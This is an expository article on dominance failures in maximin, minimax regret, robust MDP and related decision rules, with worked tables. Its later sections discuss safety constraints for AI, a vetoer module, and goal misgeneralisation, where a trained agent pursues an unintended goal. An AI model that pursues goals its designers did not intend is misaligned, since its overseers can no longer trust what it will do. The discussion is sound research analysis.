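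Iancu and Trichakis show that finding such a plan is no more complex than solving the original robust problem. They tested the method on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, and report a significant potential upside over ordinary robust solutions. The operations research society INFORMS, in a citation for the paper (INFORMS's *Dan Iancu and Nikos Trichakis*), says these plans offer an upside at "no extra cost or downside". That is true within the uncertainty set, but if z₂ turned out to be −0.1, which is outside the set, the plan that yields z₁ + z₂ would do worse than the one it was supposed to dominate.

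Later work extends the idea beyond linear programs. In *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces*, Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues (2021) prove that finding a Pareto robustly optimal solution remains tractable for semidefinite programs, in which the planner chooses a matrix. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* allows payoffs that are nonlinear in the plan but still linear in the unknown quantities, which is the linearity the argument about the interior scenario uses.

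### When part of the plan can wait

The repair can fail if the planner will learn something before she has to complete the plan. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with radiation therapy. A tumour has two parts, and each needs a total dose somewhere between 50 and 60. The doctor gives both parts a first dose, learns from measurements how much each part needs, and then gives both a second dose, where each dose must be between 20 and 40. Healthy tissue receives a fixed fraction of the total, so she wants the total to be as low as possible.

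In the worst case, the total is 60 whatever she does. Suppose she considers only plans that fix the second dose in advance. A safe plan must then total at least 60, and all plans that total exactly 60 give the same result in every scenario. None dominates another, so all are Pareto robustly optimal, and their first doses can be anywhere from 20 to 40.

But she can wait and give only what is still needed as a second dose, subject to the minimum of 20. The total is then the larger required dose or the first dose plus 20, whichever is higher. These are the totals for three plans.

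| Doses needed | First dose 25, second adapted | First dose 35, second adapted | First dose 35, second fixed at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

A first dose of 30 or less allows the lowest possible total in every scenario. A first dose of 35 never does better and sometimes wastes up to 5, so it is dominated. It passed the earlier test because that test compared it only with plans that ignored the measurements. As with the missing coin flip, a repair can detect that a plan is dominated only if the planner has included a plan that dominates it among the options.

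Bertsimas and colleagues prove that an undominated first decision exists in linear two-stage problems if the set of feasible first decisions is compact. Finding one is harder than in the one-stage case. Even before any repair, two-stage robust problems are generally NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for solving all of them is known or expected. Their general algorithm repeatedly searches for a plan and a scenario in which that plan most outperforms the current one, and these searches are also intractable in general. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest solving the searches approximately, and report that in a facility location problem even approximate solutions did substantially better outside the worst case.

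### Robust Markov decision processes

Many planning problems have no fixed number of stages. A robot crossing a room chooses a move, sees where it ends up and chooses again. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, here the places the robot might be, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it specifies a reward and the probability of moving to each state next. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The policy's return is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1.

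A robust Markov decision process replaces a single model of the transition probabilities with a set 𝒫 of possible models. Each policy π has a return ρ(π, P) for every model P in 𝒫, and its score is the lowest of these returns. An optimal robust policy has the highest score.

The word "state" has two meanings here. The robot's states are the positions it moves between, whereas a state in a decision table settles all the unknown facts. In a decision table for this problem, the rows are policies and the columns are the members of 𝒫. An optimal robust policy is then a maximin act, so it can be dominated in the same way.

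Suppose a robot can try to pick up a part in two ways, which succeed with probabilities 0.9t and 0.5t. The number t reflects how worn the gripper is, and we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. The reward for success is 1. If the robot can try again after each failure, with a discount factor of 0.9, an action that succeeds with probability q has a return of q/(0.1 + 0.9q).

| t | First action, one attempt | Second action, one attempt | First action, repeated | Second action, repeated |
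|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Both actions have their worst case at t = 0, where neither ever succeeds. Maximin therefore ranks them equally, along with every random mixture of them, although the first action is better at every other value of t. If the engineers could rule out values below 0.01, the worst chances of success in one attempt would be 0.009 for the first action and 0.005 for the second, and maximin would require the first. Minimax regret requires the first action even if those values are not ruled out.

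The dominance also depends on t being the same for both actions. If wear affected the two grips independently, t might be 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and neither action would dominate the other. A modeller who treats the probabilities for each action as unrelated can therefore make a dominated action appear undominated.

Planners need some independence to make computation feasible, however, because finding an optimal robust policy for an arbitrary 𝒫 is NP-hard. The usual assumption, called s-rectangularity, is that the probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. Within a state, the probabilities for different actions may still be linked, as they are for the robot. Planners can then use robust value iteration, which starts with a guess at each state's value, finds the choice of action with the best worst-case value in each state, updates the guesses and repeats until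 they settle.

### Best-effort policies

In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose a repair for these ties. Their motivating example is a drone flying in uncertain wind. Planning only for the worst wind is too pessimistic, because the wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy. They call a policy best-effort if no other policy weakly dominates it over the members of 𝒫. (Their term for weak dominance is "strict dominance".) An optimal robust best-effort (ORBE) policy is a best-effort policy that also has the highest worst-case return.

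They illustrate the gap between the two conditions with a two-state process. The agent starts in a state with no reward and can move to the other, where the reward is 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, the agent never leaves the first state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is optimal robust. Only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort. With their discount factor of 0.9, its return at ξ = 0.5 is about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always taking the first.

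Policies can randomise, so there are infinitely many of them, and it isn't obvious that any policy is undominated. Abate and colleagues use Zorn's lemma to prove that at least one is. Under this principle of set theory, a collection in which some members rank above others has a member with nothing above it if every chain of ever higher members has an upper bound in the collection. Here, policies are ranked by dominance. They form a compact set and returns vary continuously with the policy, so every chain of ever better policies has a limit that is at least as good as all of them. Abate and colleagues then apply the same argument to the optimal robust policies.

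The tie-breaking repair gives a more direct proof if 𝒫 is compact too. For a probability over 𝒫 that gives weight to every part of it, some optimal robust policy has the highest average return, because the optimal robust policies also form a compact set. If another policy dominated this one, it would also be optimal robust. It would have a higher return for some P and, by continuity, for all nearby members of 𝒫, so its average return would be higher, which is impossible.

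### An algorithm and its tests

Averaging over every possible set of transition probabilities would be a lot of work, so Abate and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids it. The algorithm narrows down the candidates in stages until only one is left.

1. Find all the optimal robust policies with robust value iteration.
2. Keep those with the highest best-case return.
3. Take any remaining policy and find its worst and best transition probabilities. In each state, keep the actions whose return rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst towards the best.
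4. Keep the actions whose return is rising most slowly when the probabilities reach the best case.

The second stage applies the MINthenMAX rule to policies. If only one policy survives, it must be undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a best case and would also have survived. If several survive, one may still dominate another, just as (0, 2, 3) dominates (0, 1, 3).

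The last two stages use the fact that, with the probabilities in all other states held fixed, a policy's return is a ratio of two linear functions of the probabilities in the remaining state. Three numbers determine such a ratio along a line. So if two policies have the same returns and the same slopes at both ends of the line from the worst case to the best, they have the same return all along it. Abate and colleagues argue that neither policy can then dominate the other, provided the line passes through the interior of the uncertainty set.

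The third stage seems to have a gap when a policy has more than one worst case. Suppose the robot gets one attempt, and we know only that the second action's chance of success is at least as high as the first's and at most 0.5 higher. The second action weakly dominates the first. Both have a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1, so the first two stages keep both. When the algorithm then considers the first action, it may use the worst case in which the first action's chance is 0 and the second's is 0.5. From that case to the best case, where both chances are 1, the first action gains 1 and the second only 0.5. The first action's slope is steeper only because it starts lower, but the algorithm keeps the action because of that slope.

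The proof for this stage assumes that the first action does strictly better wherever the second does worst, but the two actions tie when both chances are 0. Comparing the two returns at the chosen worst case before comparing slopes would solve the problem in this example.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on a robot that crosses a grid to reach a target in as few steps as possible. The robot stays where it is when it slips and returns to the start when it hits an obstacle. It can make each move with either of two actions. The first has a fixed probability of slipping, while the second's probability may be anything up to that value. The two actions are equally good in the worst case, but only the second is best-effort. This tie doesn't depend on any link between the actions, because the first action's fixed probability equals the second's worst value.

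They first ran PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, and varied how often the model listed the best-effort action before the other. They repeated each test ten times with different obstacles.

| States | Best-effort action listed first | PRISM chose it | Time for PRISM | Time with the second stage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never | 21.9% | 2.0 s | 3.9 s |
| 100 | Always | 89.9% | 1.9 s | 3.9 s |
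| 10,000 | Never | 21.2% | 48.9 s | 54.4 s |
| 10,000 | Half the time | 39.3% | 54.9 s | 61.2 s |
| 10,000 | Always | 85.4% | 51.0 s | 56.5 s |

With the second stage added, the program chose the best-effort action in every state in every test. The extra stage roughly doubled the time on small grids but added only about 11% on the largest, because it searches only among the policies that survived the first stage. The researchers then tested their own program on models in which the two actions' probabilities were linked. With 900 states, adding the best-case stage increased the time from about 163 to 274 seconds, while comparing slopes instead increased it to 172. Both methods found the best-effort action every time.

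The tests show that the repair is practical and that ordinary software does return dominated policies, apparently depending only on the order in which the actions were entered. They don't show how much this matters in practice, because the grid was built to have a tie in every state and the results count best-effort actions, not steps saved. If one version of a move slips with probability 0.25 and the other actually slips with probability 0.15, choosing the second reduces the average number of attempts from 1.33 to 1.18, a saving of about 12%. A real model might have many such ties or none.

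### Plans that almost tie

All these repairs apply only to exact ties. Suppose the robot's second way of picking up the part also earns 0.001 whether or not it succeeds. One attempt then yields 0.5t + 0.001, compared with 0.9t for the first way. The second action's worst case is 0.001 and the first's is 0, so maximin requires the second. It is better only if t is below 0.0025, and at t = 1 it is worse by almost 0.4. But neither action dominates the other, so discarding dominated acts changes nothing, and because the worst cases differ, a tie-breaking probability is never used.

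A planner who dislikes this result has to give up some of the guarantee. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a version in which she accepts any plan whose worst result reaches a chosen level, even if that level is below the best possible, and then discards the dominated plans. Abate and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for policies as future work. If the robot's planner accepts any worst case of at least 0, both actions qualify and both are undominated. She can then choose the first by comparing them at t = 0.5, where its value is 0.45 and the second's is 0.251. Dominance doesn't determine how low she should set the level, and maximin doesn't allow her to lower it at all.

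## Safety constraints and learned agents

A planner who gives up part of maximin's guarantee has to decide how low a result she will accept. Many safety rules fix that level in advance, as when a regulator caps a worker's radiation dose. A fixed limit can permit or even require an act that another act on the menu strictly dominates, whereas maximin and minimax regret never permit such an act on a finite table.

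### Limits that a plan passes or fails

In an invented example, a rule allows any plan whose harm never exceeds 10, then chooses the allowed plan with the highest reward.

| | Reward | Harm in state 1 | Harm in state 2 | Reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 9 | 2 | −4, 3 |
| Plan B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4, 4 |
| Plan C | 5.1 | 9 | 2 | −3.9, 3.1 |

If only A and B are available, both pass and have equal rewards, so the rule permits both, even though B does less harm in each state.

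If C is also available, the rule requires it. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much harm below the limit matters. If a unit of harm cancels a unit of reward, B strictly dominates C, so the rule requires the worse plan. Someone who thinks that harm below 10 doesn't matter has no reason to object to C, but few limits are based on that belief. Radiation protection, for example, combines its dose limits with a duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

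Choosing the less harmful of two equally rewarding plans would exclude A but not C. Excluding C requires at least a rough exchange rate between harm and reward, and people often set limits to avoid specifying one.

A limit also treats all failing plans alike. If every available plan exceeds a limit of 10, the rule permits neither a plan with harms of (11, 12) nor one with harms of (500, 900), and it gives someone who must act no reason to prefer the first.

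### When no plan can prevent the disaster

Maximin has a similar difficulty when some state is terrible whatever anyone does.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst payoff | Second-worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D | −100 | 1 | 2 | −100 | 1 | 4 |
| Plan E | −100 | 5 | 6 | −100 | 5 | 0 |

Maximin permits both plans because their worst outcomes are equal, even though E weakly dominates D. Both versions of lexical maximin require E because they then compare D's 1 with E's 5. Minimax regret also requires E, because a loss that no plan could have prevented adds no regret to either plan, which leaves only the case where E does better.

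The same problem arises in any table if we add a state in which every act has the same payoff, lower than any other in the table. Maximin then permits every act. The new state doesn't affect the other two rules, because it puts the same lowest entry at the start of every sorted row and every act has zero regret in it. A cautious modeller who adds such a scenario for completeness can therefore make maximin useless for choosing between acts, however much they differ in the other scenarios.

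As in earlier examples, adding a third act can remove minimax regret's advantage. If a desperate measure that yields (−90, −200, −200) is also available, D and E both have a largest regret of 10, so minimax regret again permits D, while lexical maximin still requires E.

### Robust satisficing

A planner can apply a limit less strictly by counting how often each option meets it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines a norm of this kind called robust satisficing, which favours the option that reaches a satisfactory level over the widest range of futures. The norm comes from Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. They can also apply the norm to probability distributions, by counting how many give an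 option a satisfactory expected result.

Suppose any payoff of at least 0 is satisfactory. The acts (−1000, 1, 2) and (−100, 5, 6) are both satisfactory only in the second and third states, so they tie. But the second act pays more in every state, so strict dominance fails on a finite table here too.

Mogensen and Thorstad recognise that robust satisficing might permit dominated options when several options are equally robust. The worry comes from the philosopher Michael Slote's version of satisficing, on which a choice is rational if it is good enough. On this view, someone may sell her house for a good price even if she could get a higher price with no extra effort. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing could instead be only a necessary condition for rational choice, so the planner could still rule out dominated options on other grounds.

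Discarding dominated options from a finite menu always leaves at least one of the most robust options. If b weakly dominates a, then b is satisfactory in every state where a is, so if a is among the most robust options, b is too. The same holds if the planner defines "satisfactory" as having a small enough regret, since b never has more regret than a.

Studies that use Robust Decision Making usually define a satisfactory option by its regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard. They treat each probability distribution as a voter who approves of every option she finds satisfactory. An older rule by Martin Starr counts only the distributions under which an option is best, so similar options can split the vote. If 60% of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the mix wins. But if two versions of the mix get 30% each, the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids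 this when the standard for approval is fixed. With a regret standard, adding an option can change which of the existing ones voters approve of.

Their other argument is that if we discovered that a runaway greenhouse effect would make the planet uninhabitable and that nobody could prevent it, we would still call it a catastrophe, even though every policy would have zero regret. That seems right about the word "catastrophe", but it matters less for choosing between policies, because an outcome that is the same under all of them gives no reason to prefer one.

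Neither standard is generally better at respecting dominance. A fixed level above 1 and no higher than 6 favours plan E over plan D, as does a regret standard whose largest acceptable regret is below 4. At any other setting, the two plans tie.

The norm also needs a way to determine which range of futures is widest. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that any measure of width behaves like a uniform probability, which a planner under severe uncertainty was supposed to do without. The result about dominated options holds for any measure, as long as adding futures to a set never makes it smaller.

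### Giving safety absolute priority

Some people think that no amount of reward can justify certain harms. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, asks how decision theory could represent the view that no number of mild headaches outweighs a life. Unlike the rules for severe uncertainty, the models Smith considers all use probabilities.

The simplest model assigns infinite disutility to a death. In one of Smith's examples, a doctor must choose between three medications that would each cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 0.2 for the first, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. Any positive chance of an infinite loss produces an infinite expected loss, so the model permits any of the three. If everyone who would react to a safer medication would also react to the riskier ones, the third weakly dominates the other two. The model also ranks one certain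 death as equally bad as two.

Smith avoids these ties by comparing expected deaths first, and expected headaches only between acts that tie on expected deaths. The doctor must then choose the third medication. If there are finitely many states and each has a positive probability, this rule excludes every weakly dominated act. Suppose b's outcome ranks at least as high as a's in every state and higher in some. Then b can't have more expected deaths than a. If their expected deaths are equal, a and b have the same number of deaths in each state, so b has fewer expected headaches.

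But the rule forbids a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive might cause a fatal accident. The usual response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, but this again creates a conflict with dominance. Suppose the threshold is one in five million, and we group outcomes that are equally bad. Someone has to take a pill from one of two piles. Each pile has ten million pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers.

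| | What the ten poisoned pills do | Chance of each fatal outcome | Expected deaths after ignoring small chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pile | Each kills one person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Second pile | They kill 1, 2, 3, … and 10 people | 1 in 10 million | 0 |

The rule selects the second pile. Yet if we match the pills one to one, each pill in the first pile is at least as good as its match in the second, and nine are better. Smith considers each pile separately and calls it absurd that someone could hand over a pill from the second but not from the first. The problem is worse in a direct choice between the piles, because the rule then requires a weakly dominated act.

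Smith proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a well-maintained car would need one, but drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not. The rule therefore counts all the poisoned pills and selects the first pile.

Smith notes that the threshold can also apply to states, so that an agent ignores the same states for every act. The rule then can't require a dominated act, since the dominating act is at least as good in the remaining states. The two acts can still tie if they differ only in ignored states, as driving with and without a seat belt might.

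### A revolver with a hundred chambers

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute prohibitions, mainly because a system that wants to kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a good reason to do so. In Barrington's model, an agent estimates how seriously each act is expected to violate its duties, rounds this estimate to the nearest multiple of some number, and breaks ties by expected value.

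This handles simple cases of dominance well. A killing reduces value as well as violating a duty, so if two small risks of killing both round to zero, the agent still prefers the smaller one. More generally, the agent chooses b over a whenever b is at least as good in every state on both duty and value and has a higher expected value, because rounding can't put b below a on duty. An agent with a pass-or-fail limit would also reject plan A if harm counted against reward in this way.

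Cases are harder when duty and value conflict. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its hundred chambers is loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

| | Chamber 1 is loaded (probability 0.01) | Another chamber is loaded (probability 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber has a small fright |
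| Don't pull | Many people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew that chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he knows neither, and the rule rounds a 1% risk of killing down to zero, so it requires him to pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake.

Barrington presents this as a violation of Savage's Sure Thing Principle, under which someone ought to do something if they ought to do it given that an event occurs and also ought to do it given that the event doesn't occur. It also violates strict dominance if we rank outcomes as the agent does when certain of them, with duty first, because not pulling is then better in both columns.

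Barrington's defence is that Ronnie's uncertainty puts him between the two cases, since the risk is too small to trigger his duty but large enough for the lives to matter. The choice seems reasonable. If ten thousand lives depended on chamber 1, pulling would risk 0.01 expected deaths to prevent 100. If we rank outcomes only by how many people die, pulling is better in the first column, so nothing dominates it. The example is therefore a stronger objection to ranking outcomes by an absolute duty than to Ronnie's decision. But anyone who adopts such a duty and also rounds small risks has to accept that the agent will sometimes choose an act that it would reject in every state.

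### From a table to a trained agent

Barrington suggests training such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. One proposal is to train two modules, a maximiser that suggests acts and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risks. If the vetoer only accepts or rejects acts, the agent avoids needless harm below the vetoer's limit only if the maximiser's reward also penalises harm. Barrington reports no experiments with these proposals.

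Training differs from choosing in a decision table partly because a learning system practises on only a sample of situations, which can hide that one policy dominates another. Suppose one policy weakly dominates another but does better in only one situation in a thousand. A random sample of a thousand situations will include no such situation about 37% of the time, and the policies will then tie. Planners face a similar problem because they rarely list every state. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate study by Robalino and Lempert whose full range of possibilities was too large to compute, so the analysts worked with 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The last step in Robust Decision Making is to search the full range for counterexamples.

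The acts are policies, usually neural networks that respond to what the agent observes. There are far too many to list, and training may settle on a policy without ever reaching one that dominates it. A policy also can't treat two situations differently if they look the same to the agent, even when the best responses differ.

The agent may eventually face a situation that is not on the list, and a policy that does better in every practice situation may do worse there. The argument by cases for choosing the dominant policy works only if one of the listed states obtains.

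### Errors in the estimates

Sampling removes the dominance failures that depend on infinitely many states. In the earlier example, act a yields 1/n in state n and act b yields 2/n. In any finite sample, each act has a lowest payoff and b's is higher, so maximin requires b if the payoffs are exact.

However, the difference may be too small to measure. With the first 1,000 states, the worst payoffs are 0.001 for a and 0.002 for b. Suppose each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimated difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.014 around a true value of 0.001, so a looks better than b about 47% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 540 times as many trial runs.

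Estimating each state's payoff separately and taking the lowest estimate would be worse still. With a thousand estimates, the lowest mostly reflects the largest downward error. For both acts it would typically be around −0.03, although neither act ever has a negative payoff.

Other comparisons are much more reliable. Averaged over the 1,000 states, b's advantage is about 0.0075. If the errors in different states are independent, the error in that average has a standard deviation of only about 0.0004, so the comparison is practically never wrong. Minimax regret also separates the acts easily when a and b are the only ones on the menu, because a's largest regret is 1, in state 1, and b's is 0. Exact ties hardly ever occur between noisy estimates, so designers who want a learned agent to break ties by the average have to treat worst cases as tied when they differ by less than the likely error.

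A weaker guarantee holds despite both kinds of imprecision. Suppose every estimated worst case is within e of the truth, and training finds a policy whose estimate is within ε of the best. Then no policy under consideration beats the chosen one by more than ε + 2e in every state. If one did, its true worst case would be higher by more than ε + 2e, so its estimate would be higher by more than ε, which contradicts the assumption about training. The same argument works for largest regrets. The guarantee only rules out uniform dominance by more than this margin, so it doesn't help in the example, where b's advantage in the last state is only 0.001.

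### Training against the largest regret

One branch of reinforcement learning, unsupervised environment design, applies minimax regret directly. A second program, the adversary, chooses the practice situations, or levels, on which an agent trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that choosing levels on which the agent does badly, which amounts to maximin, tends to produce impossible levels. An impossible level is an unavoidable disaster, like state 1 for plans D and E. Every policy fails it, so the agent learns nothing from it.

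The alternative is to reward the adversary for the agent's regret on each level. Regret is zero on impossible levels and on levels the agent has mastered. If the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the agent's policy has the smallest possible maximum regret.

In an appendix, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) connects this method to decision rules in general. It concludes that a rule respects "total domination" exactly when some way of choosing environments in response to the agent's policy would reproduce it. This condition is weak because the environment can respond differently to each policy, so a policy's value can fall anywhere between its worst and best results. The condition excludes a policy only if its best result is below another's worst. Since 2 is higher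 than 1.5, it doesn't exclude the act (1, 2) when (1.5, 3) is available, even though (1.5, 3) strictly dominates (1, 2). Minimax regret does exclude (1, 2) here, but for reasons that apply to any finite table.

### How training stalls

Beukman and colleagues describe a case in which minimax regret stops the agent from learning. Some levels are T-shaped mazes, where the agent gets 1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning away. It can't see which side the goal is on, so the best it can do is turn at random, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes that the agent could learn to solve for a reward of 0.9.

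| Regret | T-maze, goal on the left | T-maze, goal on the right | Ordinary maze | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at random, solves mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns at random, fails mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first policy weakly dominates the second, but the two tie under minimax regret. The adversary gains more from a T-maze than from any ordinary maze, so at equilibrium it shows only the two T-mazes, each half the time. The agent can't improve on T-mazes, and it no longer sees the ordinary mazes, where it could. Someone with this table could reject the second policy, but training doesn't produce the figures for ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues say that which of the tied policies the agent ends up with typically depends on chance and its starting point.

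Their remedy is to solve the game repeatedly:

1. Train the agent and the adversary to equilibrium, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that it could meet on those levels.
3. Train again on the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in new situations.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the second round of the example, the agent keeps its random turn and learns to solve ordinary mazes, which look different from T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the others. The agent can always keep its previous policy, so it need not do worse. The procedure resembles lexical maximin applied to regrets, because it addresses the largest regret before smaller ones.

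It doesn't remove every dominated policy, though, because of the behaviour it fixes. In a constructed example, the agent makes a single move and can't tell three levels apart.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, close to the wall | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Left, away from the wall | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that after the first round, the agent goes right half the time and left close to the wall half the time. Its regret is 1 on the first two levels and 0.5 on the third, so the adversary uses only the first two. The procedure then makes this behaviour permanent, because the third level presents no new situation. Going left away from the wall would have been equally good on the first two levels and 0.25 better on the third. Best-effort policies, by contrast, are undominated by definition, though the algorithm for finding them starts from a known set of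 possible models.

Beukman and colleagues also turned the procedure into an algorithm, ReMiDi, which they present as a proof of concept. In their experiments, ordinary regret-based training stopped improving early while ReMiDi kept learning, and ReMiDi did significantly better where much of the regret was unavoidable. The proofs assume finitely many levels and an exact equilibrium in every round. In practice, it is infeasible to continue until the adversary has used every level, and designers have to approximate regret because they rarely know the best possible policy for a level.

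### Learning the wrong goal

A trained agent can remain competent in a new situation but pursue something its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching its charger, and the charger is in the north corner in 999 of 1,000 practice rooms.

| | Charger in the north corner | Charger elsewhere | Average reward | Largest regret |
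|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the north corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |

Going to the charger weakly dominates going to the corner. Exactly maximising average reward or exactly minimising maximum regret would rule out the corner policy, but training is never exact. A robot trained to within 0.01 of the best average reward may still go to the corner. Training to within 0.01 of the smallest possible maximum regret prevents this, because the corner policy's maximum regret is 1 above that minimum. Regret-based training is safer in this respect because it counts a rare situation as much as a common one.

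That protection fails if the charger is in the corner in every practice room, because both policies then have zero regret and neither method can tell them apart. Even if some rooms would reveal the difference, the adversary has to find them, which may be difficult if they are one in a thousand. Regret is also calculated from the reward the designers wrote down, so it doesn't correct a mistake in that reward.

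Unavoidable regret can remove the protection too. If the robot also trains on T-mazes, where its regret can't be lower than 1, both policies have a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret permits either. The refinement by Beukman and colleagues would again distinguish between the two policies, provided the robot can tell a room from a T-maze and see where the charger is.

### Whether advanced agents would learn to avoid dominated acts

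Some writers on AI argue that sufficiently advanced agents will come to maximise expected value, because otherwise they could face situations where their own choices were certain to leave them worse off. If they were trained by reward, such losses would push them to change. Barrington disputes this for agents with absolute prohibitions. Designers could penalise the risk an agent takes as well as the result. For example, they could punish it for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. Refusing the risk would then earn more reward, so training wouldn't push the agent to abandon its prohibition.

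The reply is sound about incentives, but it assumes that the agent learns what the reward measures. Barrington admits that an agent would have to learn the probabilities of the outcomes before it could learn to recognise risk. Neither side shows how strong the training pressure against dominated policies would be. An agent that follows a dominated policy loses reward only in situations where that policy does worse. The robot that goes to the north corner loses an average of 0.001 per practice room, which may be too small to affect training.

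Theorems about ideal choosers don't fill this gap. Li and Yang's theorem concerns preferences over acts on infinitely many states, so it doesn't show that an agent trained and tested on finitely many levels will choose dominated acts. The proofs about exact maximin and minimax regret on finite tables apply only when the dominating policy is among the options and the payoffs are correct. Predictions about advanced agents also depend on how closely trained agents follow these rules, which experiments have to measure.
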